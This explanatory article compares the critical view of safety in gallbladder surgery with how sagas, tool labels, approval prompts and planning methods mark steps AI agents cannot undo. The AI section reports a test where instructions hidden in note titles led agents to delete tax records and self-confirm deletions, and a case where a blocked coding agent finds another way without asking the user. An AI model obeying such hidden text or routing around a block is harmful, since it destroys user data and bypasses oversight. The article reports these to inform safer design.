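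## Gallbladder removal: being certain before cutting

A pancreatic surgeon inspects the artery early because they are unsure what they will find, but the worst mistakes in gallbladder removal are made by surgeons who feel sure. They mistake one duct for another and deliberately cut it, and most finish the operation without suspecting a problem.

### The duct that has to be cut

The gallbladder sits under the liver and stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main channel that carries bile from the liver to the intestine. Surgeons call this channel the common hepatic duct above the junction and the common bile duct below it. Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder because of painful stones. They close the cystic duct and the cystic artery with clips, then cut through both. In keyhole surgery, they work through small openings with long instruments while watching a screen.

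Cutting the duct is the point of no return. Patients can live without a cystic duct, but if the surgeon has cut the common bile duct instead, bile from the liver can no longer reach the intestine. It can leak into the abdomen and cause a serious infection, and scarring may block the ducts later. According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025*, repairing a major injury usually means joining the remaining duct to a loop of small intestine.

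Major injuries happen in about 0.15% to 0.36% of keyhole gallbladder removals, according to a review by Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. The operation is so common that even these low rates mean thousands of injured patients a year.

The surgeon rarely has to decide quickly. Until the first clip goes on, they can usually spend several more minutes looking, call a colleague, or leave the duct alone.

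### The critical view of safety

Surgeons have an agreed test for when it is safe to cut, called the critical view of safety. *Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*, from SAGES, a US society of keyhole surgeons, sets out its three criteria. The surgeon must meet all three before clipping or cutting the cystic duct or the cystic artery.

- **A clear triangle:** the surgeon has removed the fat and fibrous tissue from the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the lower edge of the liver.
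- **A partly detached gallbladder:** the surgeon has separated the lowest third of the gallbladder from the liver, exposing the surface behind it.
- **Two structures only:** exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. These should be the cystic duct and the cystic artery.

The surgeon does not have to expose the common bile duct. If the lower gallbladder is free of everything except two structures, neither should be a main duct running to the liver. The third criterion is unreliable without the other two, because uncleared tissue can hide another duct.

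A surgeon who detaches the whole gallbladder from the liver can identify its remaining connections with great confidence. Strasberg and Brunt (2010) explain that the second criterion came from asking how little of the gallbladder a surgeon could detach and still be as sure.

The critical view marks the earliest point at which a surgeon can safely continue, unlike V1, which is the last point at which a pilot can safely stop. A surgeon who never obtains the view does not have permission to cut. The Shuttle's "two-engine" call was similar, since it meant that the crew had a new option.

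### What went wrong in 252 operations

Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, examined 252 major injuries from keyhole operations. They compared the surgeons' reports with X-rays, findings from repair operations and, in 22 cases, unedited video. This let them check what each surgeon had believed against what had happened.

They sorted the injuries into four classes.

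| Class | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| I | 7% | The surgeon cut partway into the common bile duct, usually after mistaking it for the cystic duct |
| II | 22% | The surgeon worked too close to the common hepatic duct and damaged its side, often with clips or heat |
| III | 61% | The surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct, cut through it and removed a piece |
| IV | 10% | The surgeon cut or damaged the duct from the right side of the liver |

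They also classified the main error behind each injury as one of perception, decision or manual skill. They counted an error as misperception if the surgeon deliberately cut one duct thinking it was another, or damaged an unseen duct thinking it was a safe distance away. Accidentally cutting a correctly identified duct counted as poor skill. By these definitions, 97% of the injuries were caused primarily by misperception and 3% by poor skill.

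In the class III videos, the gallbladder was stuck to the common bile duct and hid the cystic duct. The common duct therefore seemed to run straight into the gallbladder, as surgeons expect the cystic duct to do. As the surgeons cleared tissue from around the common duct, it looked more and more like the cystic duct. Way and colleagues suspect that keyhole surgeons are prone to this illusion mainly because they cannot feel the tissue with their fingers.

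In 188 of the 252 operations (75%), the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. In the other 64, the surgeon recognised the injury during the operation, but in only 15 of them early enough to limit the damage.

The 97% figure depends partly on how the errors are defined. The videos also showed that the surgeons had not opened the layer of tissue between the gallbladder and the common duct, so an analyst could reasonably call many of these errors incomplete dissection. The label matters for prevention because Way and colleagues doubted that training could do much about illusions, whereas a surgeon can finish clearing the triangle whatever they believe about the duct. The sample may also be atypical, because other doctors had referred the patients to the researchers.

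### Why "stop if unsure" is not enough

A rule to stop if unsure works only if the surgeon feels doubt, and most of these surgeons apparently felt none. By contrast, a pilot who hears a bang near V1 knows something has happened, though they may misjudge its cause.

Once a surgeon has settled on the wrong duct, later clues often fail to change their mind. Stewart and Way's *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-Operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* describes confirmation bias as noticing what fits an existing belief and ignoring what contradicts it. In the earlier study, some surgeons who found an extra duct decided it was a harmless "accessory" one. The upper hepatic duct came into view in eight of the videos. Four surgeons noticed it and four did not, and the researchers could see nothing in the recordings to explain the difference.

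X-rays taken during surgery show how strongly expectation affects a check. The surgeon makes a small cut in what should be the cystic duct, injects dye through a tube and looks at which ducts fill. If the dye does not reach the ducts inside the liver, the tube may be in the wrong place. Of 60 such X-rays taken routinely, 43 showed a bile duct injury, but surgeons read only nine of those correctly. In two of those nine cases, the surgeon had cut the common duct before the film was ready. When surgeons already suspected an injury, they found it on 17 of 18 X-rays.

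The comparison is not quite fair, because an injury that has already aroused suspicion may be easier to see. The series also leaves out patients in whom a routine X-ray prevented any injury. Way and colleagues still wanted surgeons to use X-rays more often, especially when the anatomy was hard to identify. But an X-ray protects the patient only if the surgeon waits for it and can recognize an abnormal one.

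Interviews with surgeons also suggest that "unsure" is a poor threshold. Pauley, Flin and colleagues (2011), in *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management*, asked 24 consultant surgeons to recall important decisions they had made while operating. The surgeons had made 46% of the key decisions quickly and intuitively, and 50% by comparing options. How they decided was unrelated to the time pressure they felt or to whether the operation was an emergency. Their personal tolerance for risk also influenced their decisions, so two surgeons looking at the same anatomy may disagree about whether it is doubtful enough to stop.

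Interviews of this kind probably miss the error that matters most here, because a surgeon who confidently cuts the wrong duct would have no reason to remember the moment as a difficult decision. The same limit applies to *When surgeons face intraoperative challenges* (Cristancho, Vanstone and colleagues, 2013), which draws on observations of and interviews with seven surgeons about how they handled non-routine problems.

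### A five-second pause

With a required pause, surgeons stop before the cut whether or not they have doubts. In *Intraoperative time out to promote the implementation of the critical view* (2021), Mascagni, Rodríguez-Luna and colleagues asked surgeons at an academic hospital to stop for five seconds before dividing the cystic duct and check the three criteria. Reviewers then judged videos of 343 operations from the year before and the year after the change.

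| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 171 | 172 |
| Critical view achieved | 15.9% | 44.1% |
| Switched to a fallback procedure | 8.2% | 15.7% |
| Patients with complications | 1.75% | 2.33% |

The rise in fallback procedures suggests that some surgeons looked again and changed their plan. The typical time before the first clip also rose by nearly six minutes, and most of that was probably the extra dissection needed to meet the criteria. The difference in complications is one patient, which is too small to show whether safety improved or worsened.

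The study had no comparison group from the same period, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the result. Even with the pause, more than half of the operations without a fallback lacked the full view. A surgeon who pauses alone may also look at the same picture and misidentify the duct again.

Guideline Central's *Prevention of Bile Duct Injury During Cholecystectomy* (2020), a summary of a SAGES guideline, recommends a momentary pause as good practice, though it calls the evidence insufficient. For the same reason, it makes no recommendation on whether two surgeons are safer than one.

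### A second surgeon at a set point

In 2008, a hospital in the Altona district of Hamburg required a second opinion in every general surgical operation (Thieme, 2009, *Intraoperatives Controlling (IOC) als Instrument der intraoperativen Qualitätssicherung*). Each type of operation had a "waypoint" at which the surgeon, even the head of the department, had to call in a qualified surgeon from outside the team to look. For gallbladder removal, this was after exposing the cystic duct and artery but before placing the first clip.

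The visitor could not overrule the operating surgeon, but the two had to agree on how to proceed. Surgeons could also ask for a consultation at any other time. Where two operating rooms ran side by side, the surgeons checked each other's work.

| | Routine check at the waypoint | Consultation on request |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,102 | 267 |
| Minor change | 29 | 61 |
| Major change | 1 | 99 |
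| Any change | 2.7% | 60% |

In 30 operations, the surgeon had been ready to go on, but the plan changed after a colleague's routine check. One type of minor change was to clear more of the triangle before clipping. Rosen (2025), in *Change of Plan*, concludes from the first six months of the scheme that consultation is most useful when something unexpected happens. But surgeons request a consultation only when they see a need for one, so the 60% is weak evidence about confident errors.

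Nobody knows how many of those 30 changes prevented harm. Rosen points out that the surgeons classified the changes themselves. The figures also cover all kinds of operations, and 323 that year were gallbladder removals. At the injury rate of 0.2% to 0.3% that Thieme gives, you would expect fewer than one severe bile duct injury among those patients even without the changes. A trial would need about 19,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 0.25% to 0.125%.

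Many of the hardest cases also got no second opinion under the scheme. Of 2,004 operations, 635 went without one, mostly because they were emergencies outside normal hours when only one team was on duty.

A second surgeon can also share the first one's mistake. Rosen describes a general surgeon who was removing what seemed a harmless fatty lump from a man's arm and called in an orthopaedic surgeon to look at some fibrous tissue. The orthopaedic surgeon looked without joining the operation and said it was safe to cut. The tissue was the ulnar nerve, and the patient was left with a permanently clawed hand. Rosen therefore advises surgeons who are called in for advice to verify the anatomy themselves. At Altona, the operating surgeon presented the anatomy and explained the plan, which could lead the second surgeon to see what they had just been told. Asking the second surgeon to name the structures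 first would probably make the check more independent.

### What the operation notes leave out

Hospitals can require surgeons to record the critical view, but written reports are poor evidence that they achieved it. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) compared reports from 279 operations in Tel Aviv with the majority verdict of three experts who watched the videos. Surgeons recorded the view as achieved in 92.5% of operations, while the experts found it in 74.2%. Surgeons had recorded it as achieved in 59 of the 72 operations in which the experts judged that it was not.

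Many of those surgeons may have believed what they wrote. Dayan and colleagues also mention imperfect memory, worries about lawsuits and report templates that assume success. The experts' verdict is not a perfect standard either, since all three agreed in only about 75% of cases.

Success rates can be much lower elsewhere. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a study of videos from Sichuan, China, in 2021, found that surgeons obtained the full view in 18 of 99 operations on gallbladders that were not inflamed and 6 of 61 on inflamed ones. Of 105 surgeons who answered a questionnaire, 85 understood the basic concept but only five got all three criteria right. Some surgeons may therefore record the view in the sincere but mistaken belief that they have obtained it.

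A photograph lets others check whether the surgeon achieved the critical view, but it isn't conclusive. *It’s time for a minimum synoptic operation template*, a systematic review, describes an audit of photographs from 100 consecutive operations. One expert found the critical view adequate in 52% and the other in 45%. In some of the remaining cases, the dissection may have been good but poorly photographed. In a series of 28 operations, reviewers rated 96.4% of paired front and back photographs as satisfactory, compared with 76.8% of single ones.

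The photograph can prevent an injury only if someone assesses it before the surgeon cuts. If it goes straight into the patient's file, it can help with training or a later inquiry, but by then the surgeon has already cut the duct.

### When the view cannot be obtained

Severe inflammation can fuse the tissues so firmly that trying to clear the triangle becomes dangerous. The surgeon then needs a fallback that does not depend on identifying the cystic duct. Based on expert opinion, the SAGES guideline suggests partial removal, taking out most of the gallbladder and leaving the part nearest the ducts. Patients may have a bile leak or further stones afterwards, but these are usually easier to treat than a severed common duct.

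Surgeons can also convert to open surgery, which lets them feel the tissue. The guideline makes no recommendation for or against converting to prevent injury, because the evidence is insufficient. In the series by Way and colleagues, surgeons converted 33 operations because they could not see well enough, but discovered the injury in only six. Conversion corrects a mistaken belief about the ducts only if the surgeon uses the better access to identify them again.

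Naming the fallback beforehand may make stopping easier. Rosen quotes an old saying that surgeons are "sometimes wrong, but never in doubt". Partial removal gives a surgeon who doubts the anatomy a recognised way to finish the operation.

### AI on the operating-room screen

Keyhole surgeons work from video, which a computer can analyse while they operate. Some AI systems colour the areas where cutting seems safe or dangerous, and others score the three criteria of the critical view.

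Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and examined 39 studies that developed or tested such systems. Twenty-four reported only early trials or tests on the developers' own data. Eight tested a system on later cases or at other hospitals, six used one in the operating room, and one followed a system after hospitals had adopted it. None showed that AI reduced bile duct injuries or otherwise improved patients' outcomes.

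The best-known zone system marks "Go" and "No-Go" areas. Its developers measured how well these overlapped with experts' markings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score for safe areas fell from 0.70 in their own tests to 0.58 in outside tests, where the system identified only 52% of the area that experts considered safe. The score for dangerous areas fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Researchers ran the system on videos of 11 operations with injuries and 11 without. Surgeons had worked outside the safe zone more often in the operations with injuries, but some of the movements that caused injury were inside it.

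*An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, trained on 73 videos, that highlights an "alert zone" around the main ducts. Cosma and colleagues describe a randomised experiment on recorded video in which an alert-zone system raised the share of correctly chosen safe incisions from 58% to 90%. In another experiment, colouring the anatomy changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers, and reviewers judged 70% of those changes to be safer. The remaining changes, about 8% of all answers, were not judged safer.

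AI systems that score the critical view agreed closely with surgeons in two series of 40 live operations, but few of those operations tested whether the AI could spot a missing view. In the first series, all planned operations, the AI found the view every time and three independent surgeons agreed, so a system that always answered "yes" would have scored just as well. In the second, the AI confirmed the view in 33 of the 34 cases in which the surgeons reported it and withheld confirmation in all six in which they did not. Those six cases matter most, and with so few, the system's true success rate at spotting a missing view could be as low as 54%.

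*The digital scalpel*, an August 2026 article, points out that most of this evidence comes from planned operations on gallbladders with little inflammation. Surgeons need the least help with these patients. The Tel Aviv audit included many more difficult cases, although its AI analysed recordings and did not guide the surgeons. The AI flagged 62 of the 72 operations without a critical view, but also 63 of the 207 in which the experts had found one. If it gave live warnings at these rates, about half would be false.

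High overall accuracy can hide a high rate of false detections. One system that used a fluorescent dye to find the common bile duct was right in 94% of short clips, but nearly all the clips contained the duct. The system also reported a duct in 25 of the 31 clips that had none. A system trained on visible anatomy could also make the same mistake as the surgeons in the class III injuries, where the cystic duct was hidden and the common duct looked convincingly like it.

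There is more practical evidence for AI feedback after operations. In Tel Aviv, the share of operations with a critical view rose from 39.2% to 69.2% within three months of a quality programme that used AI video analysis. At three other hospitals using a different system, 15 of 18 surgeons improved their scores. No trial has yet randomly assigned patients or surgical teams to keyhole gallbladder removal with or without live AI guidance and compared patient outcomes.

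## How software and AI agents mark steps that cannot be undone

A surgeon removing a gallbladder must be certain about one cut, but a program that books a trip may take many actions on several companies' computers, and its designers need to know which ones it can still undo. Database engineers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed, and their solution now includes a step that works much like V1.

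### Sagas and the pivot step

A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. To guarantee this, the database may lock the records involved until the transaction ends. If the transaction runs for hours, everyone else who needs those records has to wait.

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other users can work with the database between steps. If the saga can't finish, the system runs compensating actions, which offset the completed steps but may not restore the exact former state.

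Engineers now use sagas for business processes that span several services, each with its own database. Microsoft's programming guide *Saga distributed transactions pattern* divides the steps into three kinds. The program can compensate for the early steps. The pivot step is the point of no return, after which the process must finish. The steps after it must be retryable, meaning the program can safely repeat them until they succeed.

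A program that books a trip with a non-refundable fare might use this saga:

| Step | Kind | What the program does if things go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve a seat | Compensable | Releases the seat |
| 2. Reserve a room | Compensable | Cancels the room |
| 3. Charge the fare | Pivot | Undoes steps 1 and 2 if the charge fails; goes on if it succeeds |
| 4. Send the tickets | Retryable | Sends them again until they arrive |

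If the hotel is full, the program releases the seat and the traveller loses nothing. If the bank declines the card, the program releases the seat and cancels the room. But if the email server is down at step 4, cancelling would forfeit the fare, so the program keeps trying to send the tickets.

The order of the steps matters as much as their labels. If the program charges the fare before it looks for a room and every hotel is full, it can't recover the fare or complete the trip, which puts the traveller in the equivalent of the driver's dilemma zone. Booking the room belongs before the pivot, because a full hotel may stay full however often the program retries. The ticket email can come after the pivot, because it will get through eventually. Microsoft advises designers to place irreversible steps after all the critical checks, much as pancreatic surgeons now inspect the artery before they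 divide the pancreas.

Like V1, the pivot separates a period when stopping is safe from one when the operation should continue. A program can usually pause just before the pivot, which an aircraft on a runway cannot do, but the pause may have a time limit. For example, an airline might hold an unpaid seat for only 20 minutes.

The program may also be unable to determine whether it has passed the pivot. If the connection drops while the program is charging the card, the bank may or may not have taken the money. Releasing the seat could cancel a trip the traveller has paid for, and charging again could take the fare twice. One solution is to give each charge a reference number, so that the bank recognises a repeated request and doesn't charge again. Programmers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

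Compensation has limits too. According to arc42, a reference site for software designers, a saga never truly rolls back, because other people may already have seen and acted on the intermediate states. For example, the hotel may have turned away another guest while the program held the room. A compensating action can also fail. If each one works 99% of the time and a program has to undo ten steps, about one attempt in ten will leave at least one step not undone.

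### Labels on an agent's tools

The engineer who writes a saga knows every step in advance, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, often using tools that third parties wrote. So it needs a description of what each tool does.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a program called a server offers tools to the host, the application in which the agent runs. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool. A post on the MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains the labels and the values a host should assume if they are missing.

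| Label | Meaning | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add to them | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed domain | Yes |

By default, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches the outside world.

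The labels are only hints, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Under the specification, hosts must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the protocol, asked during the original review how a host could use a label it can't trust. The designers compromised by letting each host decide how much weight to give the labels. Where users need a guarantee, the blog post recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment.

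Even accurate labels do not identify the pivot step. Reserving a room and charging a fare both add a record at an outside company, so a server author could reasonably give the two tools the same four labels. The traveller can cancel the room but can't recover the fare. Sending an email also adds something without deleting anything, but the sender can't take it back. A tool that moves files to a recycle bin may count as destructive, although the user can easily restore them.

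Many server authors add no labels to their tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those in the official registry that run on the user's own computer. Only 195 started and responded, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no labels. Almost every server labelled either all of its tools (72 servers) or none of them (122). In a set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no labels, so studies of popular servers will overstate how common labels are.

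### Servers and hosts that leave the question to each other

A label protects the user only if a host acts on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of servers and hosts to see whether either prompts a person before a destructive action. They defined "destructive" broadly, to include sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands.

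They estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. Of the 41 open-source hosts and programming kits they examined, 32 had no approval step by default. Only one, the coding agent Codex CLI, used the labels to decide whether to ask for approval. Most of the others asked for approval on either every ordinary call or none.

Some of these gaps arise because the developers of servers and hosts each expect the other side to ask the user. One mapping server's developer turned its confirmation off by default, reasoning that hosts check destructive calls themselves. A database server asks the user before deleting a whole database, but goes ahead if the host has no way to pass on the question. Of the 32 hosts and kits with no approval step of their own, 26 also do not pass on such questions by default. Of 168 destructive tools that ask by default, 130 could still run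 without an answer from a person. Similarly, nobody passed on the report of low cloud to the crew bound for Norfolk Island, who carried on because they had heard no bad news.

Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the default settings let the tool run without a person's approval. The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications. Every application counted equally, however many users it had, so these percentages don't estimate how often real destructive actions run without approval.

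Some servers require the agent to set a "confirm" option before they delete anything. This safeguard is weak because the agent can set the option without asking anyone. In one test, researchers asked agents to delete an old note, and hid among the titles an instruction to delete some tax records as well. Across all test conditions, four low-cost models deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs, while a fifth never did. When the server required confirmation and the hidden text did not mention it, the models still confirmed and deleted the records in 127 of 169 attempts. Newer and larger models may resist better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly more robust to such hidden instructions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

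If hosts asked users to approve every tool that lacks a "safe" label, the share of unapproved pairs would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairs would involve destructive tools that their authors had labelled harmless. But users would also get many needless questions. For tools that looked destructive in the first search but turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the host or server asks would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Users who have to approve nearly everything may stop reading what they approve.

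### Letting a model decide when to ask

When an agent operates a web browser, labels on its tools are little help in judging whether a step can be undone, because the tool may just be a mouse click, which can open a menu or buy a car. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes a model that looks at a screenshot and proposes the next click or keystroke.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system that combines fixed labels with a model's judgement. Its developers gave each type of action one of three labels:

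- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file: the system asks the user to approve it.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling a page: the system carries it out.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button: a language model looks at the proposed action and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

This limits the model's judgement to cases where a fixed rule would be useless. But the system checks each action just before carrying it out. The user approves the overall plan earlier, and each step of that plan contains only a title, some details and the agent that will do it. A user could therefore approve a travel plan without learning which step commits them to it.

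OpenAI's browser agents follow a similar principle. The *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions, refusal of some high-risk tasks, and active monitoring. It gives mistakes that are hard to reverse as one reason for these measures. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that ChatGPT Agent built on Operator's controls and added more. OpenAI has also tested how well the models restrain themselves in realistic browsing and office tasks. It found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised payments or deleting data.

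Cursor, the coding tool company, uses a small model to review its coding agent's actions. The reviewer can open files before it decides, because whether a script is safe to run depends on what it contains. When the reviewer blocks an action, it sends the coding agent the reason, and the agent can often find another way without asking the user. However, this means one model is checking another with no person involved.

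Users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks before each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

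Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. Monitoring is reasonable for most coding, where a user who notices a mistake a minute later can usually restore the old file. It protects much less against irreversible steps. An agent may send a message within a second of deciding to, too fast for anyone watching the screen to react.

### How often agents do something irreversible

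If irreversible actions are rare, an agent that asks only before taking them would ask few questions. Anthropic's study has the best available estimate of how rare they are. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public interface, and had Claude, the company's own model, classify each one from its context. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

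The figure describes individual calls, not tasks. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, about a third of tasks with 50 calls would include at least one, but they probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions, so nobody can calculate from these data what share of tasks include an irreversible call.

Software engineering also accounted for nearly half of the calls in the sample. An agent that edits the same file 40 times adds 40 reversible actions to the count, while one that makes a payment adds only one irreversible action. The share of irreversible actions could therefore be much higher in customer service or finance, and the overall share could rise as agents do more of that work. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover only one company's models.

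A reviewer who judges each call alone can also miss a permanent loss. If an agent deletes both a backup and the original, the data is gone, but a reviewer who sees only one deletion may classify it as reversible because the other copy could still exist. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its researchers from reading customers' records. Some of the calls were probably tests with no real effects, which would make the share of real irreversible actions lower.

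Irreversible actions are also hard to pick out because they are rare. Suppose a reviewing model catches 95% of irreversible actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 actions, 80 are irreversible. The model flags 76 of them and 496 reversible ones, so if it asks the user about every flagged action, 87% of its questions are unnecessary. Fixed labels reduce this problem if they clear most reversible actions before the model reviews them, as Magentic-UI's "never" label does for scrolling.

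### Agents that can undo their work

Researchers have also tried to make more of an agent's actions reversible, often by using sagas. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when it sets up the workflow, and the system runs them in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS records its actions and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse each batch.

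*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model at critical points, such as working out which inputs a compensating action needs. If the model invents a booking number, an action meant to undo a mistaken booking could cancel someone else's room.

*Cordon* (2026) delays the point of no return. The agent can change its own files freely, but the system holds back anything that affects the outside world until it has checked the whole batch. If the check fails, the system discards the batch before it has any outside effect. Once the system has released the outside effects, it can only record them or try to compensate for them. This would suit an agent that drafts 50 emails, but it suits a travel booking less well because the agent may need the airline's reply before it can choose a hotel.

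Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, studied what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working. They sorted actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can exactly reverse, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes what it can from that point on, and replans the rest. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it produced results about as good as starting over while wasting about one-fifteenth as much completed work.

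They also argue that a better model can't remove the loss caused by an action the agent has already taken. If an agent has paid a non-refundable fare and the user now wants to stay at home, it can't fully satisfy the user. The remedies are to add a way to cancel or to postpone the payment. A more capable agent might still have foreseen the problem and asked before it paid.

Research on long-running agents rarely includes a way to undo what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. It found none that tested whether an agent can reverse its external actions after its permission has lapsed. For example, an agent might be allowed to book a room on Monday but no longer be allowed to cancel it on Friday.

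### What the labels leave out

Most of these labels describe a tool or a single action, and they rarely include a time. Suppose the hotel allows free cancellation until 18:00 on Thursday, cancelling can take 10 minutes if the hotel's system is slow, and the traveller usually takes two hours to answer a message. If the agent needs the traveller's decision, it has to ask by 15:50. Like the driver at the amber light, it has to act well before the final limit. The label "compensable" is correct for the reservation at 15:50 but wrong at 18:01, although neither the tool nor the booking has changed.

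The labels also tend to leave out partial remedies. The airline won't refund the fare, but it may let the traveller change the date for a fee or keep a credit for another flight. The label "irreversible" is accurate about the money but omits both options. Shuttle controllers had a separate call for each abort option because a crew that could no longer return to Florida could often still reach Spain.

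Some newer designs do more than label an action with a single word. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds a category for actions that an agent can partly compensate for. It sorts actions when an organisation writes its policy, and requires explicit authorisation for those the agent can't compensate for. Before a task starts, Zhai and colleagues calculate a "reversibility ratio", which is the share of available tools that have no effects or whose effects the agent can exactly undo. For the travel booking, the ratio is two out of four if the airline and hotel both allow free cancellation. Charging the fare first wouldn't change the ratio, so the ratio can't show where the point of no return lies.

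Two designs from October 2026 come closer to showing users how they can back out. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an agent whose rollback window previews which completed steps it can restore and marks those it can't. The user sees this before choosing to undo, but only after the steps have run. *POLAR* gives each action a graded reversibility score and shows how to undo it before the agent acts. But neither the score nor the undo method shows how long the action will stay reversible, and labels like these still largely lack such deadlines.

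The common standards are further behind. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July revision, lists no change to the four labels. Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface*, which covers labels for tools that websites offer to agents, has a read-only label and a warning about untrusted content, but nothing about undoing an action. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering whether labels should be able to change between calls. Any such change would have to wait at least until the next version of the specification, which the protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules for 30 March 2027.

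Developers could already add a cancellation deadline to a tool, because MCP lets them attach custom information to it. An organisation that runs both the server and the host could use the deadline immediately, but other companies' hosts would ignore a field they don't recognise.

The deadline is also hard to put on a tool in advance because it varies by booking. The same reservation tool may offer one room with free cancellation and another with none. The interest group is also discussing labels on a tool's responses, which could include the deadline for the room the agent has just booked. But to show the traveller the deadline before they approve the plan, the agent would have to look up the hotel's terms with a read-only tool and copy the deadline into the plan.

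## Computing where a plan's point of no return lies

A program can calculate where a plan's point of no return lies, much as an airline calculates V1, if it has a model of what each action does. Labels on an agent's tools aren't enough to locate that point, because they describe only one action at a time. The method of calculation comes mainly from automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs search for sequences of actions that lead to a goal.

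### When an action is reversible

In planning, a state is a complete description of the situation, such as which rooms a travel agent has reserved and what it has paid. An action is reversible in a state if, after the action is taken there, some sequence of available actions leads back to that state. Eiter, Erdem and Faber introduced these sequences, called reverse plans, in 2008. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) puts them into a more general framework.

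They call an action uniformly reversible if the same reverse plan works wherever the agent takes the action. Switching on a lamp qualifies because switching it off always undoes it, but moving a file to the archive folder doesn't, because the reverse plan depends on which folder the file came from.

Finding a reverse plan can take an enormous amount of computation. A system with only 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, and the way back may pass through many of them. Morak and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-hard if the reverse plan can be any length, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an impractical amount of time. They therefore proposed faster methods that find some reverse plans and miss others. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extended the definitions to general templates,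 such as "cancel any booking", and found that no program can answer some of the resulting questions in every case. A travel booking with four steps and a few ways to cancel is far easier, because a program can try every option.

### The same state or a safe one

A user who wants to back out rarely needs the exact earlier state. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a shopping agent that places an order for an item in its cart. To get back to a cart with the item in it, the agent must cancel or return the order, search for the item again and add it again. If returning a shipped item costs 10 units and every other action costs 1, getting back costs at least 3 units before shipping and at least 12 afterwards. The cost has no upper limit, because the item may keep selling out before the agent can add it to the cart.

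But a user who has changed their mind only wants to be rid of the order. If an empty cart and a refund count as safe, getting back to safety takes 1 unit before shipping and 10 afterwards, and the agent never has to search again. Similarly, a rejected takeoff leaves everyone on board safe, even though the aircraft is on the runway with hot brakes rather than back at the gate.

Restoring the old state can also do harm. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, added another person's change, and then restored the saved original copy. This returned the file exactly to its original state but erased the other person's work. They consider an action exactly reversible only if the agent has a full record of the earlier state and permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

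### Working backwards from safety

To find the latest safe stop, a program can start from the safe states and work backwards:

1. Choose the safe states, such as "no booking and no money lost".
2. Find every state from which one available action is certain to lead to a safe state in time. Add these states to the set, and repeat with the larger set until it stops growing.
3. Follow the plan forwards and mark the first step that could lead outside the set.

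Each state has to include the time, because in the earlier hotel example the agent can still get out at 17:50 but not at 17:51.

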